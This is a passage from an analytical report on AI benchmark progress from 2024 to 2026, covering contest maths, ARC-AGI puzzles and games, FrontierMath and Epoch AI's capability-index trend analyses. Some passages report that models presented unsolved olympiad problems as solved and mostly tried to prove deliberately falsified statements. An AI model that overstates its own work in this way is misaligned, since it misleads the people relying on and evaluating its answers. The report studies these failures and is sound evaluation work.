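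Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was the worst case, scoring about 40 points above the prediction. DeepSeek had reported 50.0% for it on AIME 2024, and subtracting 40 points leaves roughly GPT-4o's score. The AIME result is therefore poor evidence that Alibaba had matched o1-preview. The gap also makes it more plausible that leaked problems raised R1's score on that exam.

But it can't explain most of o1's jump. If o1's 74.4% was 20 points too high, the gain over GPT-4o would still be 45 points, or 2.5 logits instead of 3.3. The February 2025 HMMT tournament gives more direct evidence, because o1 came out two months earlier and the problems could not have been in its training data. Models from before September 2024 scored under 10% on that tournament, and Balunovic and colleagues found a marked rise with o1 and the reasoning models that followed.

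New contests can include problems similar to ones already online. A search found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems, but of only one HMMT problem. Most of these problems were easy and hardly affected the results.

### AIME and GPQA run out of room

GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT 2025, while the top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports that a year later GPT-5.5 reached 97% on the 2026 editions of both, equivalent to one wrong answer on a 30-problem exam. AIME had few earlier scores to compare with o1's, and within a year of o1, models were scoring so high that the exam could show almost no further improvement.

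Saturation also hides large differences between models. On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 7.5 points behind GPT-5. On recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming, GPT-5 solved 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12.5% when both had the same code tools.

GPQA Diamond lasted somewhat longer. GPT-5 scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's test, leaving about 30 questions unsolved, some of which may be faulty. Before o1, the best score was rising by about 16 points a year and had reached 59.4% in June 2024. At that rate, it would reach 100% around the end of 2026. The score expected now is therefore nearly the same whether the trend broke sharply or never broke, so only results from late 2024 and 2025 can show which happened.

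### From final answers to proofs

AIME and GPQA give credit for a correct answer however the model found it. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through AIME, asks for complete proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six 2025 USAMO problems to reasoning models, in most cases within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Four graders, all of whom had been on a national olympiad team or in the final selection for one, marked the anonymised proofs, with two independently scoring each problem out of seven points. For five models added later, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the grading was not fully anonymous.

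| Model | Points out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| R1, original version | 2.0 | 5% |
| o1 Pro | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2% |

The seven weakest models, including o1 Pro and the original R1, produced 168 solutions, and only one earned full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' output almost always presented the problem as solved. The most common errors were unjustified steps, and o3-mini's solutions often skipped a crucial step as trivial. Models also generalized from a few small cases without proof, which is often enough to get the right answer on AIME.

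Some mistakes seem to come from how developers trained the models. In one problem, models had to find every positive integer k that makes a certain expression a whole number for all n. Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that the answer is all even k, but gave only 2 as its boxed final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. On this evidence, reasoning training had made models much better at finding answers but hardly any better at justifying them.

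That was no longer true a few months later. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, a Google DeepMind model scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that IMO coordinators graded it, and The Independent quotes the IMO's president confirming the score. OpenAI also claimed a gold-level result but had not officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). It tested an experimental model on the same problems and announced the result itself. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's claim that the model used only general-purpose techniques and was not specific to the IMO. Outsiders could not check that claim.

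The previous year, Google DeepMind had reached the silver standard with 28 points, using two specialised systems that worked in formal languages, so people had to translate the problems for them. Willison notes that the 2025 result came from one model, without translation and within the contest's time limit.

Publicly available models were well behind. Balunovic and colleagues had six models each write 32 proofs per problem and judge their own proofs in a knockout tournament to choose the best. GPT-5 did best with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. One grader who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without selection.

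By spring 2026, commercial models had caught up.

| Competition | Best score | Model | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | 5% | R1 and Grok 3 | Experts from the research group |
| IMO, July 2025 | 38% | GPT-5 | Experts from the research group |
| IMO, July 2025 | 83% | Google DeepMind's entry | IMO coordinators |
| Putnam, December 2025 | 86% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with extra software | Official jury |
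| USAMO, March 2026 | 95% | GPT-5.4 | AI judges, then expert review |

The first row leaves out models that the group later counted as released after the 2025 problems. The original study lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as an earlier release, and including it would raise the 5% to 25%. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on USAMO 2026, but its system card dates from April, a month after the exam. The Putnam is an undergraduate contest, and the DeepSeek system's 86% would have placed it among the top three human contestants. No officially certified AI score from the 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai in July, appears to be public.

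The rise from 5% to 95% on USAMO is a gain of 6.0 logits in a year, almost twice the gain from GPT-4o to o1 on AIME. The comparison is rough because USAMO awards partial credit and its problems change every year, but the gain is too large for these details to explain.

Better automatic grading may have helped. In 2025, o3-mini gave the USAMO proofs up to 22 times as many points as human graders did, so it would have been useless as a source of rewards in training. In 2026, GPT-5.4's marks for three leading models were all within one percentage point of the human marks. With a grader that close to human marking, developers could reward proofs much as they had rewarded final answers, although the 2026 results do not show how any developer trained its model.

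### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3-preview's result on the original puzzles. Its puzzles still use coloured grids but are harder to solve by brute-force search, usually because they combine several rules. In one puzzle, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes outside it, and fit each into the hole with the same outline. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. About three quarters of human attempts at the final puzzles succeeded.

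The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, or fewer than four of 120 puzzles. Also on ARC-AGI-2, o1 Pro scored 0.9% and the brute-force program that had won the 2020 contest scored 1.6%. ARC Prize does not consider scores below 5% meaningful, so the new test could barely distinguish o3 from a system with no language model.

Scores soon rose. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 contest reached 24% that November with a small model, at $0.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the same model scored 54% at $31 with software from the company Poetiq that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. The software added about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost, compared with the 5 points that o3-preview gained from extra attempts on ARC-AGI-1.

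The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 84.6% in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 95.0% in its own results table. The benchmark had been too hard for o3, but it was nearly saturated less than a year and a half later.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell. It has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, over several levels that build on one another. At least two of ten people with no preparation completed each game.

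The score compares the number of actions that a model and a person need. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score for a completed level as

level score = min(1.15, human actions / model actions)²

where the human figure comes from a middling performer among those who finished the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels at human pace earns 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions, it earns 10%.

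At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The squared formula exaggerates the failure, but only to a degree. ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least roughly (1/5)², or 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight.

Scores then rose quickly. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All these results come from ARC Prize's own minimal test software, or harness, which is the same for every developer.

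Astra scored 99.9% in a different harness that kept its hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores. Switching off Astra's reasoning mode in that harness lowered the score only to 96.7%, so the harness mattered far more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same pair of scores for Astra.

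The harness had been in dispute since July, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features and got 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect as a tripling, so its starting score was probably higher than the official 7.8%, perhaps on a different set of games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if a developer offers them to all its customers and did not design them for the benchmark. Some of the early failure evidently occurred because models had to play without access to their earlier reasoning. For the trend, 62.7% is the right figure to compare with the 0.50% at launch.

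Astra was also efficient in a way that o3-preview was not, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in the harness that kept its reasoning. But the 62.7% run was still expensive, at $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. People received roughly $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research problems, rose similarly. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If those 19 had been impossible to get right, the first score would have been about 8% on the other 31, and the rise would have been almost as large.

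OpenAI's access to FrontierMath matters less for a near-perfect score than it did for o3-preview's, because a near-perfect score requires solving many of the Tier 4 problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI.

### Training aimed at the tests

ARC Prize's organisers suspect that models had in effect been trained for the first two versions of their test. As one piece of evidence, *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them. The model had received the puzzles as arrays of digits, and ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours.

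This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not that Google had trained it for the test. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with much code and discussion about them, so an ordinary collection of web text would contain them. The organisers could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how practice could help even though every hidden puzzle is new. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, most hidden ones would closely resemble puzzles the model had already practised. The organisers believe this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or by design.

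The contest entries show that specialised training alone can produce high scores. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, more than o1 at high effort. DeepSeek's R1, which is nearly 100,000 times larger, scored 15.8%. A network with only 7 million parameters has almost no general ability, so a high score on these grids does not require general ability.

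For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to make practice less useful by publishing only 25 demonstration games and basing the hidden ones on different mechanics. A test with Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that narrow preparation can transfer very poorly. Software that researchers had tailored to a few public games raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

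Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. ARC Prize credited its 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. But Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thought this was consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. His results are the best available evidence that some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to that kind of game.

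### Were the gains of 2024 narrow?

The low first scores may show that o1 and o3 had learned little beyond contest answers and one type of puzzle. The rapid gains that followed may instead show that the models' training method worked far more widely once developers applied it to other tasks.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO proofs | 5%, March 2025 | 95%, March 2026 | 12 |
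| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, spring 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | about 10 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 |
| MathArena Apex | 0%, August 2025 | 80%, by May 2026 | 9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 |

The first scores are weaker evidence of narrowness than they look, because people design new benchmarks to be hard for current models. Apex is the clearest case. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how researchers collected difficult problems from 2025 competitions and kept the 12 that every model they tried had failed. The initial score was therefore zero, and it doesn't measure how those models did on ordinary new problems.

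Choosing problems that models fail can't explain all of the low scores, though. The USAMO's organisers did not choose its problems to defeat language models, and o1 Pro still earned only 3% of the points. People found ARC-AGI-2 harder than ARC-AGI-1 but solved most of it, while o3's score fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The abilities of o1 and the released o3 were narrower than their best scores suggested.

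The climbs also have a selection problem, since the table contains only tests on which models improved a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes results where they had not. The best model could prove only 17% of a set of statements from recent research papers when the proofs had to be written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The paper also tested models by altering true results to make them false and asking for proofs. GPT-5.5 declined or spotted the error in 72% of cases, but the next best model in the paper's main comparison did so in only 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5%. The USAMO graders had noticed in 2025 that models tended to claim they had proved everything, and this was still common a year later.

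The rising scores also do not isolate the effect of reasoning training. The top models in the table's last column of scores had newer base models, more data and better supporting software than o3. OpenAI attributes Astra to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The results are what one would expect if the method behind o1 extended to proofs, puzzles and games, but they do not show that it would have done so without the other improvements.

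Reasoning models did well almost at once on new contests in a familiar format, such as HMMT 2025, but started near zero when the format changed. They then took between six months and a little over a year to reach high scores. New formats were still a problem in March 2026, when the best models had passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2 but scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. This supports the middle position that the models of 2024 had narrow skills, which developers could extend to new kinds of task quickly, but only with further work. The date of a jump on any one benchmark therefore depends both on when developers began working on that kind of task and on how fast models were improving in general.

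## December 2025 to September 2026: statistical tests for a break

Testing whether AI progress as a whole sped up requires a measure that combines many benchmarks over several years, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between December 2025 and September 2026, Epoch AI published three analyses of the index's trend. All three found faster progress from 2024 onwards, but they differed on the rate and on when the change occurred.

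### Many tests on one scale

The index borrows its method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one number for its capability, θ. Each test has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

score = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose capability θ equals the test's difficulty b should score 50%. The formula can be rearranged as logit(score) = a(θ − b), so the index extends the logit scale to many tests at once.

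Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point increase in capability raises scores by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI. A large score increase on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI can therefore reflect a fairly small increase in capability.

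Two models that have no test in common can still be compared if a third model has been run on both of their tests. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, with an index value of 142 and scores of 78% on practice AIME exams and 19% on FrontierMath. For simplicity, this example assumes that both tests have a slope of 0.1. The logit of 78% is 1.27, so the difficulty of the AIME exams is 12.7 points below the model's index value, at about 129. The logit of 19% is −1.45, so the difficulty of FrontierMath is 14.5 points above it, at about 156. A weak model that scores 50% on the AIME exams is therefore about 27 points below a strong model that scores 50% on FrontierMath, even if neither has been run on the other's test.

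A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume any trend over time.

The data don't determine the zero point or unit of the capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to set the scale by fixing the capability scores of two models.

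Summarizing each model with a single index value is a simplification, but it predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the index accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. It does worse on SWE-bench Verified, the software-engineering test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its index value implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower.

### A bend in April 2024

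For the analysis of December 2025, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and picked out the 17 models that had set a record on release. It then fitted a line with one bend:

y(t) = a + b·t + g·max(0, t − T)

The rate is b before the date T and b + g after it. This is the earlier equation for a trend break with the level shift, d, fixed at zero, so the line can change slope at T but not jump. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for T and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors.

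The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The rate of progress nearly doubled, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data at random and refitted the line.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| New rate / old rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
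| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable parameters. Epoch AI compared the two using standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. On the stricter one, the Bayesian information criterion, the data favoured the bend by a factor of 5.7. If a bend and a straight line were considered equally likely beforehand, this gives the bend a probability of about 85%. The 17 data points therefore provide fair but not overwhelming evidence of a bend.

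Ho and colleagues give a reason for more caution. They searched much the same data for a break and also arrived at April 2024, but the speed-up was 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for a positive result. When they ran the search on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% when the data were noisy. Even if the search caught every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6.

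### Eight curves on four measures

A bend is only one way for progress to speed up, and the December analysis did not test smooth curves that steepen gradually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, did. It compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line with at most one bend, at whatever date fits best
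- five curves that steepen smoothly, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date

Epoch AI fitted each of them to four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index for WeirdML V2. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI took its logarithm so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. It built the two indices by applying the item response formula to individual results. The mathematics index covered the range from the hardest MATH problems to FrontierMath.

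Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts rather than by their fit to past data. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, measured the curve's prediction error on models from the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. For example, the ECI record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year. A line through those two scores predicts 131.5 for December 2024. The full o1 scored 142.7, so the forecast was 11 points too low.

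Separate lines for reasoning models and all other models had the smallest errors on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. These lines showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves fit almost as well on any single measure, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than that it did so in one step. The split also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models were worth separating, which no forecaster knew in early 2024.

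More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held when it repeated the comparison with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with daily values interpolated between records.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts, with no sign of acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a set-up that Epoch AI thinks developers have not targeted with reinforcement learning. But the results go back only about a year before the first reasoning models, which is too short a period to establish the earlier rate of progress well, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

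### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two trend lines with models released up to that summer. Record-setting reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for record-setting conventional models.

The reasoning line is based on 13 models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), and the conventional line on 10, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which is a simplification. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, answered without a long chain of thought and scored 140.6, nearly 3 points above the conventional line extended to that month.

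The record among reasoning models has risen at a nearly constant rate, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. This does not fit a one-off jump in 2024 followed by a return to the old pace.

| Analysis | Starts in | Lines | Old rate | New rate | Faster rate begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | December 2021 | One line with a bend | 8.3 | 15.5 | April 2024, estimated |
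| April 2026 | March 2022 | Separate, by type of model | – | 2 to 3 times the old rate | With the first reasoning models |
| September 2026 | March 2023 | Separate, by type of model | 6.4 | 14.2 | September 2024, by definition |

The September rates in the table are the slopes of Epoch AI's published lines before rounding.

The new rates are close, but the old ones differ, mainly because the data start at different points. In the December table, the record rose by 22 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4's release, and by only 4 in the next 15 months, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The old rate of 8.3 averages the fast and slow periods, while starting with GPT-4 leaves out the fast one and lowers the old rate. The acceleration of 2024 may therefore have been partly a recovery from an unusually slow year. The evidence for this is weak because few benchmarks cover models from before 2023, and Epoch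 AI warns that those models' scores are highly uncertain.

### Why the bend comes before o1

The April date is five months before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini, and even the upper end of the interval, 19 August 2024, is three weeks before it. Taken at face value, the estimate means that the acceleration began before reasoning models were released.

The method is partly responsible. If the record jumps in September and then climbs faster, a line that can't jump has to begin climbing earlier to reach the higher scores. The September 2026 lines give an idea of the size of this effect. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the conventional line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross

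4.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

before that date, in early February 2024. A break that really happened in September, with a jump, could thus easily show up as a bend in the spring.

A dating error also seems to have moved the bend slightly. The December table lists one Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132.3, dated 24 May 2024. The September 2026 table lists two versions, one from May at 127.2 and one from late September at 132.7. The December table apparently pairs the later version's score with the earlier date, which created an unusually high record in May. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the next record instead, the same method places the bend in mid-May 2024, five weeks later but still four months before o1.

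### The size of the jump

When o1-mini came out, the record rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 to 136.6. At the conventional models' rate of 6 points a year, that is

(136.6 − 130.0) / 6 ≈ 1.1 years of progress

The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which makes the jump equivalent to between 0.5 and 1.3 years of progress. That range does not include the uncertainty in the rate of progress. The jump equals 0.8 years at 8.3 points a year, but 2.2 years at the rate of 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

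The two releases were twelve weeks apart, so by AI Impacts' measure o1-mini was about 0.9 years ahead of trend. This is far less than the 56 years for o3-preview on the ARC puzzles and close to the ten months for o1 on GPQA.

The gap between the fitted lines estimates the level shift better than the gap between two models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly below the line for conventional models. By that estimate, the shift was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

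o1-mini's score was not even a clear outlier. For mid-September 2024, Epoch AI's conventional line comes with a 90% prediction interval of 127 to 138 for the next record, and o1-mini is inside it. The full o1 is not. It scored 142.7 in December, when the interval ended at 139.

In the longer run, the change in slope mattered more than the jump. By June 2026, the reasoning line was 18 points above the extended conventional line, with 4.7 points due to the jump and 13.5 to the steeper slope. This comparison assumes that conventional models would have kept improving at their old rate, which their record gives some reason to doubt.

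### Conventional models sped up as well

If reasoning training alone caused the acceleration, conventional models should have continued at their old pace. The same table shows that they did not.

| Record-setting conventional models | Rise in ECI | Time | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 126.2 to 130.0 | 15 months | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 130.0 to 137.6 | 8 months | 11 |

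Between the endpoints of the second period, four conventional models set records for their type, three from Google and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini 168 days after o1-mini's release. On these figures, conventional models improved from mid-2024 at a rate much closer to the reasoning models' 14 points a year than to the 3 points a year conventional models had gained before.

Comparing endpoints is fragile because each rate depends on only two models. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier rate could be anything from zero to 7 points a year. GPT-4.5's interval gives a later rate between 7 and 14. A constant rate of about 7 is therefore just possible, at the edge of both ranges. The early values are also unsteady, as the updated GPT-4 of June 2023 scored 4.3 points below the original.

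However, the models in between make a constant rate less likely. GPT-4 is 3 points above Epoch AI's straight line for conventional models, the four record-setters from the first half of 2024 are 1 to 3 points below it, and the last four are above it again. This pattern appears when a straight line is fitted to data that curve upwards.

METR's time horizons are a useful second series because they come from timed tasks, mostly in software, rather than exam scores. The figures below are Epoch AI's copy of METR's results from before METR revised its set of tasks.

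| Model | Release | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12 to 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 30 minutes | 14 to 59 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 46 to 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 109 to 1,225 |

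The horizon doubled about every 8.5 months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every 4.3 months from that model to Claude Opus 4.5. o1-preview barely improved on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model released six weeks later, had a longer horizon than o1-preview. The intervals overlap heavily, but nothing in this series suggests a jump in September 2024.

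Epoch AI dates the bend in the time horizon to October 2024 and finds a speed-up of 40%. The bend is half a year later than on the ECI and smaller, partly because the series starts with GPT-2 in 2019. The horizon doubled about every 6.5 months from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4, then grew more slowly over the following year. Here too, the acceleration looks larger when measured from the slow period just after GPT-4.

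There are several possible reasons why conventional models sped up:

- Developers may have used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they trained models to write long chains of thought. The progress would then have the same source as o1's, but would have started earlier and in models that Epoch AI classes as conventional. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strength on software tasks fits this explanation, although Anthropic has not published enough about its training to confirm it.
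- Models released after September 2024 may have learned from the output of reasoning models. This can't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June.
- GPT-4 may have been so far ahead in 2023 that other developers spent a year catching up, during which the record hardly moved. Ordinary improvements in data and scale would then have looked like an acceleration once they passed it.
- The speed-up may be noise, or may come from the tests in the index.

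The first explanation best fits the timing and the later pace of reasoning models, but the index can't distinguish it from the third. Epoch AI makes a similar reservation. Within a few months, developers began to use more compute per answer, rely more on reinforcement learning and have models write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all three changes, so the separate lines can't show which of them mattered.

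### Is a point always worth the same?

The index's arbitrary units are not a problem by themselves, because a speed-up from 6 to 14 points a year is the same speed-up in any unit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes this argument and adds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

That last claim, however, depends on Epoch AI's assumption that the S-shaped curve σ, which sets the spacing between models, has the same basic shape for every test. A different curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently. If a point at the reasoning models' level represented 0.45 times as much real progress as a point at the conventional models' level, 14.2 points a year would equal 6.4, and the change in slope would vanish. Benchmark scores alone can't rule this out, because nobody has an independent measure of capability to check the spacing against.

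Some comparisons don't depend on the spacing. It took 168 days for a conventional model to pass o1-mini. At 207 days after the release of the full o1, Kimi K2 was still below it, though their intervals overlap. These lags suggest that the gap was real and not closing, but they are too few to establish a rate.

METR's horizon has a natural unit, minutes of human work, and it agrees fairly well with the index. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When it launched the index, Epoch AI estimated that about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. By that estimate, 6 points a year means a doubling every 10 months, and 14 points a year means one every 4.3 months, close to the rates in METR's own data. The two scales therefore match, but this doesn't show that either is proportional to capability. A doubling from 5 to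 10 minutes need not be as big an advance as one from 5 to 10 hours.

### Checkable tasks and changing tests

The three measures that sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and developers have worked hard to improve on them. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. This doesn't undermine the finding of acceleration in mathematics and programming, but the analyses include no long-running measure of, say, writing or legal advice that could settle how general the acceleration was.

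A more serious possibility is that the tests changed along with the models. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. If models gain 20 points a year in mathematics and 5 in everything else, an index that weights the two equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of mathematics to 80%, the index rises by 17 points a year, even though neither ability is improving any faster.

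The formula corrects for tests that are harder or steeper than earlier ones, but it assumes that all the tests measure the same underlying ability. If newer tests measure a somewhat different ability, that alone can bend the index. METR's series could have a similar flaw, because its shortest tasks are single steps in software work and its longer ones need many steps in a row. Any model that improves steadily could appear to speed up when it moves from the short tasks to the long ones. The agreement between the two series would then partly reflect this shared flaw.

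The WeirdML result also fits this explanation. WeirdML is the only measure that shows no acceleration, and because it is a single test with a shallow slope, a change in the mix of tests could not have bent its trend. But the result fits equally well with Epoch AI's explanation that developers did not train for that kind of task.

The mathematics index covers only one subject and still sped up, which partly answers the objection that the mix of tests changed. But it too combines older, easier tests with newer, harder ones. Comparisons on a single test avoid this problem. When Epoch AI ran GPT-4o and o1 on the same problems, o1 scored much higher, so a changing mix of tests can't have produced the whole jump. A changing mix is harder to rule out as the cause of the change in slope, because no single test was both easy enough to measure GPT-4 and hard enough to separate the best models of 2026.
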